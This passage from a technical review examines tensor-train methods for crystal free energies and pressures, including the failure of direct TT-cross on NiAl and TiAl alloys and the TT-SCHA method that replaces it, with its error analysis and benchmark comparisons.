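The press release's claim that the method works with machine-learned potentials is better supported, since the tensor train needs only energies. The number of reference simulations required limited the tests, and Truong and colleagues chose a MEAM potential for tin because thermodynamic integration needed so many. They tried only one machine-learned potential, and it was the only potential for which rank 1 was insufficient.

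## Where the direct method fails: crystals of two elements

Copper, argon and tin crystals each contain a single element. In November 2026, Alexandrov and Petsev reported tests of direct TT-cross on two ordered alloys, nickel–aluminium (NiAl) and titanium–aluminium (γ-TiAl). The energies were good, but the pressures were too unreliable to use, so Alexandrov and Petsev replaced the method with one that uses tensor trains only for averages over a harmonic reference crystal.

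In NiAl, each element forms a simple cubic lattice, and every atom sits at the centre of a cube of eight atoms of the other element. In γ-TiAl, layers of titanium alternate with layers of aluminium. Both alloys have a known element on every site, so the Boltzmann factor still has a single peak, as it does for copper.

### Two alloys at rank 1

The main test cells had 128 atoms for NiAl and 108 for TiAl. Each cell had the volume at which the crystal's pressure is zero at absolute zero, so all the pressure comes from thermal motion. This is a stricter test than the one on compressed copper, where static pressure could hide a thermal error.

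Between 100 and 800 K, the rank-1 energy was within 1 meV per atom of the molecular dynamics value for NiAl and within 3 meV for TiAl. This agreement is weak evidence, because equipartition alone is as accurate for NiAl. At 800 K, the thermal part of NiAl's potential energy is 103.2 meV per atom in the simulation and 102.6 meV by equipartition.

The computed NiAl pressure was 6 to 7% too low in Cartesian axes (the atomic coordinates of the 2025 method) and 14 to 16% too high in normal modes. At 300 K, where the simulated pressure is 1.97 GPa, these errors are about −0.13 and +0.3 GPa. For TiAl, the pressure was only 1 to 2% too high. Alexandrov and Petsev do not say which coordinates gave the TiAl figure or why the error is smaller for this alloy.

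### Coupling between the sublattices

One source of error is the coupling between the two elements' lattices, which Alexandrov and Petsev isolate exactly for linear springs. They fix one aluminium atom to remove the rigid shifts, list the nickel coordinates first and the aluminium coordinates second, and divide the Hessian into blocks:

H = [A, C; Cᵀ, B]

A contains the stiffnesses within the nickel sublattice, B those within the aluminium sublattice, and C the coupling between them.

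Now integrate over the nickel positions. If the nickel atoms were frozen, the aluminium atoms would feel the stiffness B. Because the nickel atoms can follow, the stiffness falls to B − CᵀA⁻¹C. The determinant of H is the determinant of A times that of this softened matrix, which gives

det H = det A × det B × det(1 − M), with M = A^(−1/2) C B⁻¹ Cᵀ A^(−1/2)

and therefore

Z = exp(−βU₀) × Z_A × Z_B × det(1 − M)^(−1/2)

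Z_A and Z_B are the integrals for each sublattice with the other one frozen. The eigenvalues of M lie between 0 and 1. Each is the fraction of its stiffness that one pattern of motion loses when the other sublattice can move in response. For the earlier pair of atoms with c = 0.5, M is the number 0.25. The last factor is then 1.15, so leaving it out makes Z 13% too small, as before.

In the 128-atom NiAl cell, M has 189 nonzero eigenvalues, the largest of which is 0.987. This eigenvalue belongs to long waves in which the two sublattices move almost together. Such waves take very little energy unless one sublattice is frozen. The sum of −ln(1 − μ) over all the eigenvalues μ is 85.7, so the product Z_A × Z_B is too small by a factor of about 4 × 10¹⁸. This determinant gives the figures quoted earlier for 100 K, which are −2.88 meV per atom in the free energy and +0.095 GPa in the pressure.

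Based on the figure of 0.095 GPa, a 1% expansion raises the sum by about 2 from 85.7. The sum can change because NiAl has three kinds of bonds (nickel–nickel, aluminium–aluminium and nickel–aluminium), which may soften at different rates.

Omitting this coupling alone would lower the pressure by about 14%, twice the Cartesian error, so the other omissions at rank 1 must partly offset this drop.

### Why normal modes overshoot

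Normal-mode coordinates diagonalise the whole Hessian, so a rank-1 train in them includes det(1 − M) exactly but omits the anharmonic coupling between modes. The coupling between sublattices therefore cannot explain the error of 14 to 16% in these coordinates.

Alexandrov and Petsev point out that the pressure depends on the stiffness "at thermal amplitude", meaning the stiffness when heat has displaced the atoms. A fibre along one normal mode hardly samples that stiffness. At 300 K a typical atom in NiAl is displaced by about 0.065 Å along each axis, but this displacement comes from all 381 modes, and a single mode supplies only about 0.003 Å. With the other modes frozen, the fibre measures the stiffness with the atoms almost on their sites. In a larger cell, each mode moves each atom less, so the error should grow. It was 11.5% in a 54-atom cell at 300 K, compared with at least 14% for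 128 atoms.

Some of the error may be specific to this potential. LAMMPS reads it from a table and interpolates with cubic curves, so the third derivative jumps at each table point. The change of a stiffness with volume is also a third derivative. Alexandrov and Petsev found that the thermal pressure per kelvin falls from 81 bar at low temperature to 67 bar at high temperature, and that smoothing the pair function over 0.03 Å removes 91% of this anomaly. Thermal motion also smooths the function, but a single mode moves the atoms too little to smooth it much. Alexandrov and Petsev do not connect the anomaly with the rank-1 error, but 81 is 21% more than 67, so a calculation that uses only the stiffness at the lattice sites would overestimate the pressure by roughly this much.

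### Raising the rank

A higher rank should recover the missing coupling. To test this, Alexandrov and Petsev used the 54-atom NiAl cell, which has 159 coordinates without the rigid shifts. They wrote the energy as a harmonic part plus a remainder W, which gives the exact identity

Z = Z_harmonic × ⟨exp(−βW)⟩

where the average is over the harmonic crystal. They then applied TT-cross to exp(−βW). The program chose its own pivots by the maximum-volume rule, starting from three random sets at each rank. The pressure came from volumes 0.4% above and below the central one, with the central volume's pivots reused at both. In the normal modes of the ordinary Hessian, the results were:

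| Rank | Error in ln Z | Pressure error | Largest condition number | Core-seconds per run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | +0.764 | +11.5% | 1 | 64 |
| 2 | +0.125 | +2.9% | 1,600 | 182 |
| 3 | +0.074 | +2.8% | 3,700 | 443 |
| 4 | +0.045 | +2.2% | 26,000 | 935 |
| 6 | +0.007 | +2.0% | 510,000 | 2,124 |

The errors in ln Z are relative to Monte Carlo sampling of the same average, and the pressure errors are relative to molecular dynamics.

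The free energy is accurate at every rank. Even at rank 1, the error of 0.764 in ln Z is only 0.37 meV per atom. The pressure becomes much more accurate at rank 2 but barely improves after that. Monte Carlo sampling of the same average gives a pressure within 0.3% of molecular dynamics, so the remaining 2% error comes from the tensor train.

Such a small bias is hard to remove because the pressure is calculated from the difference between two nearly equal values of ln Z. For this cell and step, an error of 0.05 in that difference shifts the pressure by 0.042 GPa, or 2%. Normal modes from a thermally averaged Hessian did no better, with a pressure error of 10.9% at rank 1 and 2.0% at rank 6.

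Large condition numbers also occur in problems other than alloys. *Who can compete with quantum computers?* (2026), a set of lecture notes on tensor networks, explains that the pivot matrix gets closer to singular as the algorithm adds pivots. The remedies described earlier would not add the terms that a rank-6 train lacks.

The calculation also took a lot of computing time. For comparison, a molecular dynamics run of 1,024 NiAl atoms at 300 K took 109 core-seconds and gave the pressure with a standard error of about 0.1%.

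### New pivots at each volume

Reusing pivots might cause the 2% bias, since the best pivots at one volume may not be the best at another. Alexandrov and Petsev therefore repeated the rank-4 calculation with a new pivot search at each volume, using five starting sets, two sizes of volume step and both kinds of normal modes.

With new pivots, the pressure varied between starting sets by 4 to 15%, compared with 0.6 to 4% with reused pivots. The average error relative to Monte Carlo ranged from −6.6 to +3.1%, changing sign from case to case. In one run, new pivots changed ln Z by +0.071 at the smaller volume and by −0.142 at the larger one, which together lowered the pressure by 0.18 GPa, or 9%. The new searches shared only about 1% of their pivots (counting heads) with the search at the central volume, so the errors no longer cancelled in the difference in ln Z between the two volumes. Five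 starting sets were too few to determine whether reuse causes the bias.

These trains also represent the integrand poorly. At 200 points drawn from the quadrature weights, the root-mean-square error of the rank-4 train was 82 to 100% of the integrand's root-mean-square value. A train that returned zero everywhere would have an error of 100%. The good values of ln Z therefore depend on errors that cancel in the average.

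### Two different Cartesian calculations

In Cartesian axes the adaptive search failed at every rank. At rank 1 the error in ln Z was −88.8 and the pressure was about 45 times too high. At ranks 2 to 6 the program could not produce a pressure at all. This seems to contradict the modest error of 6 to 7% reported for the same axes, but the two calculations differ in three ways:

- The first used 128 atoms and the second used 54.
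- The supplement labels the first result "independent-atom", which fits the 2025 formula with its one pivot at the energy minimum. The second calculation started from random pivots and searched for better ones.
- The second applied TT-cross to exp(−βW), which need not peak at the lattice sites.

The position of the pivot is a more likely explanation than cell size, which is unlikely to matter this much. The Cartesian pressure varied by 68% across starting sets, whereas the normal-mode pressure at rank 1 was the same for all of them. An unstable inverse cannot be the cause at rank 1, because the pivot matrix is then a single number.

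The choice of integrand could explain why the search goes wrong. Alexandrov and Petsev do not specify the harmonic part for the Cartesian run. If it consisted of independent springs, exp(−βW) for the earlier pair of atoms would be exp(cxy), which keeps growing as both atoms move farther in the same direction. The maximum-volume rule would then place the pivot at a corner of the grid, far from the arrangements that contribute most to the integral.

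Fixing the pivots in advance did not make higher ranks reliable. In another test on the 54-atom cell, with pivots set by the thermal widths, ranks 2 to 8 gave pressures between −3.9 and 7.6 GPa, compared with 1.96 GPa from molecular dynamics.

### Many weak couplings

Alexandrov and Petsev attribute the high rank to the number of anharmonic couplings. Each normal mode extends over the whole crystal, so any two modes stretch the same bonds. The fourth-order part of a bond's energy then contains the product of the two modes' squared amplitudes, yₖ²yₗ². With d modes there are d(d − 1)/2 pairs, or 12,561 for the 54-atom cell. Doubling the size of the crystal roughly halves the strength of each coupling but quadruples the number of couplings.

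A cut in the middle of the train separates 79 modes from 80, and 6,320 of the pairs have one mode on each side. Alexandrov and Petsev prove that when simple products couple every coordinate on one side to every coordinate on the other, the rank is generally the number of coordinates on the smaller side, plus at most 2. The same argument applies to products of squares. The quartic energy alone can therefore need a rank of about 80, and the Boltzmann factor is the exponential of this energy.

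A simplified case shows why weak couplings do not help much. Suppose that 80 separate pairs lie across the cut and that each pair's function has just two terms, the second a tenth the size of the first. For one pair, rank 1 captures 99% of the function's squared size. For all 80 pairs together:

| Rank at the cut | Share of the squared size captured |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 45% |
| 6 | 47% |
| 81 | 81% |
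| 3,241 | 95% |

Raising the rank from 1 to 6 barely helps, because the 80 next-largest terms are equally important and this adds only five of them. The bound that Rohrbach and colleagues proved for linear springs behaves similarly, because the number of independent couplings across the cut appears as an exponent.

Changing coordinates does not solve the problem. In Cartesian coordinates, the anharmonic forces act only between nearby atoms, but the harmonic coupling is strong. Switching to normal modes removes the harmonic coupling but spreads the anharmonic coupling over every pair of modes.

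### Back to copper, argon and tin

In the 2025 tests, trains of rank 1 or 2 gave good energies, pressures and a phase boundary. These results do not establish the stronger claim by Alexandrov and Petsev that the Boltzmann factor of crystals of identical atoms "has rank one or two". The argument from mode coupling applies equally to crystals of a single element, since 54 copper atoms also have 12,561 pairs of modes.

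Strong coupling between sublattices also occurs in crystals of one element. A body-centred cubic metal can be divided into the same two interlocking lattices, with all eight nearest neighbours of each atom on the other lattice. A single element has the advantage that all bonds of the same length and surroundings are alike, so the factor that rank 1 omits may change little with volume. In iron, Gannarelli and colleagues found that it hardly changed. The TiAl result suggests that this factor can also change little in a crystal of two elements.

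The alloy tests therefore do not show that the copper results are wrong, and Alexandrov and Petsev did not rerun the copper calculations. At copper's highest density, an error of 6 to 7% in the thermal pressure would be only about 1% of the total pressure, so it might not be visible in the plots.

The argon result is more open to doubt, because its agreement with molecular dynamics depends on a second fixed pivot. The NiAl pressures show that, with fixed pivots, a higher rank does not necessarily give a more accurate answer. Alexandrov and Petsev do not say whether the NiAl pivots lay on the superdiagonal, as the argon pivots did, so argon may not have the same problem. Truong and colleagues could test this by repeating the argon calculation at ranks 3 and 4 and with several distances between the pivots. If rank 2 is enough, the pressure should stay the same.

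## TT-SCHA: tensor trains for the averages of a harmonic reference

Alexandrov and Petsev replaced direct TT-cross with TT-SCHA, which avoids building a tensor train for the whole Boltzmann factor. The method starts from a crystal with linear springs and adapts the springs to the temperature. It then adds corrections built from averages that each involve only one atom and its neighbours. It uses tensor trains to compute part of these averages.

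### The best harmonic crystal

D. J. Hooton proposed the self-consistent harmonic approximation (SCHA) in 1955, and Choquard and Werthamer developed it further, according to *Anharmonic free energies and phonon dispersions from the stochastic self-consistent harmonic approximation* (2013).

The starting point is a trial crystal of coupled springs with the energy

U_Φ = U₀ + ½ uᵀΦu

where Φ is a stiffness matrix that need not equal the Hessian. If W = U − U_Φ is the difference between the real and the trial energy, the earlier identity for a harmonic reference becomes

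Z = Z_Φ × ⟨exp(−βW)⟩

which is exact for any Φ. The average of an exponential is never smaller than the exponential of the average, so Z is at least Z_Φ exp(−β⟨W⟩), and therefore

F ≤ F_Φ + ⟨W⟩

This is the Gibbs–Bogoliubov inequality. Every set of springs gives an upper bound on the free energy, so the best set is the one with the lowest bound. Setting the derivative of the bound to zero gives

Φ = ⟨∇²U⟩

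The stiffness Φ must equal the curvature of the true potential energy, averaged over the motion of the trial crystal. That motion depends on Φ, so one solves the equation by iteration. The quasiharmonic approximation instead takes the curvature at the lattice sites. *Pressure and stress tensor of complex anharmonic crystals* (2018) explains that the two curvatures agree if the potential is harmonic.

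In general, the average positions of the atoms are adjustable too, as in *Second order structural phase transitions, free energy curvature, and temperature-dependent anharmonic phonons* (2017). In NiAl and TiAl every site is a centre of inversion, so the average force on each atom is zero, and only Φ has to change.

### One oscillator, three iterations

In units where kT = 1, a single oscillator with potential U = ½x² + 0.025x⁴ has a potential curvature of 1 + 0.3x². For a trial spring of stiffness φ, the average of x² is 1/φ, so each iteration replaces φ with the average curvature, 1 + 0.3/φ. The table lists free energies relative to that of the oscillator without the x⁴ term.

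| Iteration | Stiffness φ | Upper bound on F (kT) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 1 | 0.0750 |
| 1 | 1.3 | 0.0602 |
| 2 | 1.2308 | 0.0596 |
| 3 | 1.2438 | 0.0596 |
| Limit | 1.2416 | 0.0596 |

The first iteration overshoots because the starting spring is too soft, so the curvature is averaged over too wide a range of motion. After that, each step reduces the error about fivefold, or more than tenfold for the pair terms of NiAl, which make up nearly all of Φ.

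The free energy converges faster than the stiffness. At φ = 1.3 the spring is 4.7% too stiff, but the bound is only 0.0006 kT above its minimum because it is flat near that minimum.

The exact free energy is 0.0571 kT. The remaining error of 0.0025 kT does not shrink with more iterations, because the true distribution of x is not Gaussian.

### Terms beyond the bound

To recover the difference, Alexandrov and Petsev expand the logarithm of ⟨exp(−βW)⟩:

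F = F_GB − (β/2)κ₂ + (β²/6)κ₃ − (β³/24)κ₄ + …

F_GB is the lowest upper bound, κ₂ is the variance of W, and κ₃ and κ₄ are its third and fourth cumulants, which describe the skewness and the tails of its distribution. An expansion of this kind fails when the reference is far from the real system, as in the earlier example of a spring whose stiffness rises fourfold. The SCHA condition helps because it removes the linear and quadratic parts of W on average. The corrections then begin with the cubic part:

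F_b = −(kT/12) Σ X²ₖₗₘ

Xₖₗₘ is the average third derivative of U/kT along three modes, with each mode's amplitude measured in thermal widths. Xₖₗₘ grows as the square root of T, so F_b grows as T². F_b, called the bubble term after its diagram, can never raise the free energy.

Three terms grow as T³. The first contains the squares of the average fourth derivatives, the second combines two third derivatives with one fourth derivative, and the last combines four third derivatives. The oscillator above is symmetric, so only the first term is nonzero, and it equals −0.0032 kT. Adding it changes the error from +0.0025 to −0.0007 kT.

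In a crystal the three terms can largely cancel. For 108 atoms of TiAl at 800 K, they are −23.9, +62.8 and −58.6 meV, which add up to −19.7 meV, while the cubic term is −321.3 meV. Omitting any one of the three would therefore cause a larger error than omitting all of them.

Small cells allow a direct check against thermodynamic integration. In a 16-atom NiAl cell at 800 K, the exact free energy is 20.3 ± 0.7 meV below the bound. The cubic term accounts for 17.7 meV and the T³ terms for another 3.1 meV. In the 128-atom cell, the result with the cubic term alone is 31.5 ± 2.9 meV too high, and adding the T³ terms reduces the error to 6.3 meV, or 0.05 meV per atom.

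### One atom and its neighbours

All these terms require only averages of the second, third and fourth derivatives of U over a Gaussian distribution. The potentials for both alloys are embedded-atom potentials, which have the form

U = ½ Σ v(rᵢⱼ) + Σ g(ρᵢ), with ρᵢ = Σ f(rᵢⱼ)

Here v is a pair potential, ρᵢ is the electron density that the neighbours supply at atom i, and g is the energy of placing the atom in that density. Alexandrov and Petsev split g around the average density ρ̄:

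g(ρ) = g(ρ̄) + g′(ρ̄)(ρ − ρ̄) + remainder

The first term is a constant. The second is a sum over neighbours, so it can be added to the pair potential. Each pair term depends only on the three components of the difference between two atoms' displacements. A grid of 24 points per axis, or 13,824 in total, is enough to average it. NiAl has 336 such pairs to evaluate and TiAl has 268.

The remainder depends on all the neighbours at once, and the NiAl calculation includes 168 of them, with 504 coordinates. TT-SCHA therefore uses a tensor train for this part. To a good approximation, the remainder is proportional to (ρ − ρ̄)². If ρ were a sum of functions of one coordinate each, a train of rank 3 would represent this square exactly. Its cores would work like those in the earlier running-total example, but would also carry the square of the total.

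Alexandrov and Petsev choose coordinates in which the density is nearly such a sum. In a 54-atom NiAl cell at 300 K, the sum accounts for about 98% of the variance of the density, and five coordinates account for at least 97% of the sum's variance. The program limits the rank to 6 for the remainder and to 10 for its derivative with respect to volume, which is needed to calculate the pressure.

TT-cross builds these trains. The remainder is largest at the edges of the grid, where the atoms hardly ever go, and the maximum-volume rule would put the pivots there. Alexandrov and Petsev therefore multiply the function by the square root of the Gaussian weights before the search and divide the cores by the same factors afterwards. In a test on 54 atoms, where the true mean remainder was 0.090 meV, the unweighted search gave 0.68 meV and the weighted search gave 0.088 meV at rank 3.

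The program can get the average derivatives without differentiating the train, because for a Gaussian distribution the average of a derivative equals the average of the product of the function and a known polynomial. The polynomial is a product of one-coordinate factors, so the program can include each factor when it sums the corresponding core. The result is a product of small matrices, as for the integral itself.

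In the 54-atom test at 300 K, the remainder computed with the tensor train supplied only 0.5% of the stiffness matrix and 0.7% of the pressure, and ordinary three-dimensional integration supplied the rest. The remainder still matters at the accuracy that Alexandrov and Petsev aim for. Between 600 and 1,000 K, omitting it raises the free energy by 0.4 to 0.7 meV per atom in both alloys and lowers the NiAl pressure by 66 to 120 MPa.

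### Why the cost does not grow with the crystal

In a perfect crystal, all atoms of one element have the same surroundings. Two remainders, one for nickel and one for aluminium, are therefore enough for a crystal of any size. The stiffness matrix repeats in the same way, so the program stores only the springs between one atom of each element and its neighbours up to five unit cells away.

The averages also require the correlations between the displacements of neighbouring atoms, which depend on vibrations throughout the crystal. The program calculates them with a Fourier transform over wave vectors, inverting a 6 × 6 matrix for each one (two atoms with three directions each). Larger cells have more wave vectors, but the matrix stays the same size. On one core, the SCHA calculation for NiAl takes 69 to 72 seconds for any cell from 250 to 65,536 atoms, and 81 seconds for 524,288 atoms. An earlier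 version of the program, which stored the full matrix, took 1,183 seconds for 1,024 atoms.

The cubic and T³ terms become integrals over wave vectors in an infinite crystal, with up to nine dimensions. Alexandrov and Petsev evaluate most of these integrals at Sobol points, which are designed to fill the space evenly, with a few random shifts. The variation between shifts gives a standard error of 0.2% for the cubic term and 1 to 2% for parts of the T³ terms, so the result has some sampling error, although they describe it as having none. The error hardly affects the accuracy, since 0.2% of the cubic term is about 0.004 meV per atom for NiAl at 800 K.

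### Comparison with 65,536 atoms

The main test compares the infinite-crystal results with molecular dynamics of 65,536 atoms between 600 and 1,000 K, at one fixed volume for each alloy. The reference free energy at 600 K comes from the Frenkel–Ladd method and has a statistical error of 0.004 meV per atom. Alexandrov and Petsev extended it to higher temperatures by integrating the simulated energy. Each TT-SCHA value is the average of three runs with different starting pivots.

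| | NiAl | TiAl |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Largest difference in free energy (meV per atom) | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Largest difference in entropy (k per atom) | 0.0012 | 0.0021 |
| Largest difference in internal energy (meV per atom) | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| Largest difference in pressure (MPa) | 20 | 6 |
| Simulation cost (core-seconds) | 463,000 | 411,000 |
| TT-SCHA cost, one run (core-seconds) | 1,110 | 830 |
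| Cost ratio, one run | 420 | 500 |
| Cost ratio, three runs | 140 | 165 |

The 2025 tests lacked this comparison of absolute free energies. It is demanding because the coupling between the nickel and aluminium sublattices alone contributes about 17 meV per atom at 600 K, an estimate scaled up from the earlier figure for 100 K. An error of 0.13 meV is less than 1% of that contribution.

The free-energy difference is systematic, however, with TT-SCHA lower by 0.11 to 0.13 meV per atom at every temperature and in both alloys. The missing higher-order terms are unlikely to explain this nearly constant offset, because the error they produce should grow with temperature. Alexandrov and Petsev do not identify the cause. Without the T³ terms, the NiAl free energy would agree to 0.01 meV at 600 K but would be 0.34 meV too high at 1,000 K. Since the offset hardly changes with temperature, it has little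 effect on the entropy.

The pressure difference in NiAl grows from 5 MPa at 600 K to 20 MPa at 1,000 K, where it is 0.8% of the total. By a rough estimate, including the next order in the expansion would reduce it to between 2 and 8 MPa. Alexandrov and Petsev say this does not establish the cause.

A second comparison, with simulations of 1,024 atoms at the volumes where the static pressure is zero, shows how much each part contributes to the pressure (in GPa):

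| | NiAl, 300 K | NiAl, 800 K | TiAl, 300 K | TiAl, 800 K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SCHA alone | 1.934 | 4.920 | 1.486 | 3.863 |
| Cubic term | 0.027 | 0.166 | 0.027 | 0.163 |
| T³ terms | 0.002 | 0.029 | 0.002 | 0.022 |
| Total | 1.964 | 5.115 | 1.514 | 4.048 |
| Molecular dynamics | 1.974 | 5.125 | 1.512 | 4.042 |

For NiAl at 800 K, SCHA alone is 4% too low. The cubic term reduces the error to 0.8%, and the T³ terms reduce it to 0.2%. The error of direct TT-cross at rank 1 is 6 to 16%.

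### What the factor of 420 measures

The ratios of computing effort depend heavily on the choice of reference. The simulation's statistical error of 0.004 meV per atom is about 30 times smaller than the difference between the two methods, so a simulation accurate to 0.13 meV per atom would need only about a thousandth of the sampling. The actual reduction would be smaller, because each run needs time to settle and a small cell adds finite-size errors. But the iron results of Menon and colleagues suggest that a few thousand atoms would be enough for this comparison.

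Smaller simulations confirm this. To compute the pressure of NiAl at 800 K, TT-SCHA took 260 core-seconds, while a simulation of 1,024 atoms took 130. To compute the free energy of the 128-atom cell, an early version of TT-SCHA took about half as long as a series of simulations with an error of 3 meV per cell. Alexandrov and Petsev write that this "is not a speed advantage".

The more certain advantage is the lack of statistical noise. Repeated runs with fixed pivots give identical numbers, which helps when computing small free-energy differences.

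### Thermal expansion, elastic constants and frequencies

From the pressure at several volumes, Alexandrov and Petsev found the volume at which each crystal has zero pressure. When heated from 400 K to 600, 800 and 1,000 K, TiAl expands along each edge by 0.314, 0.662 and 1.038%. Zope and Mishin developed the TiAl potential used in these calculations, and had obtained 0.32, 0.67 and 1.05% with it from Monte Carlo simulations. Their quasiharmonic value at 1,000 K, with the same potential, was 1.18%, so the anharmonic terms matter at that temperature.

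Elastic constants describe how strongly a crystal resists being stretched or sheared. For TiAl, the constant for stretching along one axis of its square layers falls from 171 GPa at 300 K to 115 GPa at 1,000 K. The abstract reports agreement with published elastic constants to within 1 GPa, but that comparison is for a static lattice at absolute zero, so it checks the potential and the way the program strains the crystal, not the tensor train. The paper doesn't compare the high-temperature values with published ones, though they fall with temperature as expected. They are also the results most sensitive to the pivots, because they are second derivatives of the free energy. At 1,000 K, single runs vary by up to about 5 GPa, and the average of nine runs has a standard error of at most 1.7 GPa.

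The eigenvalues of Φ, once divided by the atomic masses, also give frequencies. The lowest one in the 128-atom NiAl cell rises from 2.30 THz for the static lattice to 2.77 THz at 800 K. Alexandrov and Petsev present these as the crystal's vibration frequencies at that temperature. Monacelli, Bianco and colleagues warn against this interpretation in *The Stochastic Self-Consistent Harmonic Approximation* (2021), because Φ only sets the width of the trial distribution. According to *Mode-coupling theory of lattice dynamics for classical and quantum crystals* (2023), the curvature of the free energy with respect to the average positions is a more consistent choice.

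### A fault in the thermostat

These tests revealed the 15 meV disagreement, described earlier, between two series of simulations of the 128-atom NiAl cell. The TT-SCHA free energy was 8 meV below the molecular dynamics value and 5 meV above the Monte Carlo value, so it could not show which was wrong. Alexandrov and Petsev settled the question with the harmonic test crystal.

The molecular dynamics used a Langevin thermostat, which applies a random force and friction to every atom. An option in LAMMPS subtracts the average random force from every atom to stop the crystal from drifting. But a nickel atom is more than twice as heavy as an aluminium atom, so subtracting the same force from both upsets the balance between the random forces and friction. On the harmonic crystal, the free energy came out 16.0 ± 2.4 meV per cell too high. The error disappeared when Alexandrov and Petsev turned the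 option off or gave both elements the same mass.

The other fault was in Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which generates each new arrangement by following artificial dynamics for a fixed time. If a mode completes a whole number of half-periods in that time, it returns to the same displacement or its mirror image, and the simulation hardly explores that mode. On the harmonic crystal this caused an error of −21.9 ± 6.5 meV, which was removed by using random trajectory lengths.

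With the real potential, only the thermostat option made a measurable difference. The corrected simulations give a free energy 3.3 ± 1.5 meV per cell below TT-SCHA, or 0.026 meV per atom.

### Sampling the same averages

Most SCHA calculations today are stochastic: they estimate the averages from random arrangements. The program that Monacelli and colleagues describe repeats four steps:

1. Draw a set of arrangements from the Gaussian distribution of the trial crystal.
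2. Compute the energy and forces for each one.
3. Average them to get the upper bound on the free energy and its derivatives.
4. Change the average positions and the stiffness matrix to lower the bound.

Because energies and forces take the most computation, the program reuses the same arrangements for several updates. It reweights each arrangement by the ratio of its probability under the new Gaussian to its probability under the old one.

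Each estimate typically takes 100 to 1,000 energy evaluations, according to *Crystal structure prediction with nuclear quantum and finite-temperature effects* (2026). *Hessian-informed machine learning interatomic potential towards bridging theory and experiments* (2026) describes a calculation with at most 30 rounds of 500 arrangements each. The energies can also come directly from DFT. For scandium fluoride, *First-order correction to the self-consistent harmonic approximation free energy* (2026) reports 200 DFT calculations per round to find the average positions in the cubic phase, and 1,000 for the curvature of the free energy.

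Alexandrov and Petsev tested how much noise the sampling adds. For 54 atoms of NiAl, even 40,000 random arrangements left an uncertainty of 1.5% in the stiffness matrix. The noise has little effect on the upper bound, which is flat near its minimum, but it affects the corrections more, since the sampled values of the cubic pressure term differed from the tensor-train values by up to 20%.

Stochastic SCHA, however, is much more general. It needs only energies and forces, whatever their source, whereas TT-SCHA has to split the energy into pair terms and a remainder. Stochastic SCHA also includes zero-point motion, which TT-SCHA leaves out. In principle, TT-SCHA could use the same averages for a quantum trial crystal, because the positions would still have a Gaussian distribution, though a wider one. The cubic and T³ corrections would need new formulas.

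### Where the method applies

TT-SCHA describes vibrations around one crystal structure at temperatures well below melting. Alexandrov and Petsev have tested it only on two ordered alloys, each with one embedded-atom potential, and their argument for a low rank does not cover other kinds of potential. The copper potential used by Truong and colleagues has the embedded-atom form, with a negative square root as the function g, so the method should work there too. The tin and argon potentials do not have this form.

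The expansion in powers of temperature is asymptotic, so adding more terms may eventually make the result worse. Alexandrov and Petsev have no proof of how far it can be trusted, so they use the ratio of the T³ terms to the cubic term in the free energy as a practical guide. Between 600 and 1,000 K, this ratio rises from 0.08 to 0.13 in NiAl and from 0.06 to 0.09 in TiAl. They make no claims for temperatures at which the ratio is not small. Higher-order corrections are also harder to justify in strongly anharmonic crystals, according to *Mode-coupling theory of lattice dynamics for classical and quantum crystals*.

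The results still depend on the starting pivots, though far less than in direct TT-cross. The standard deviation of the pressure between runs is typically 2 to 4 MPa, and at most 8.9 MPa. Using up to four sweeps and a maximum rank of 12 did not reliably reduce this variation, so Alexandrov and Petsev average three runs.

Other groups have to request the code to repeat the calculations. According to a note in the paper, Alexandrov and Petsev prepared it with the assistance of Claude Sonnet 5.5, a language model from Anthropic, but the note does not specify what the model contributed.
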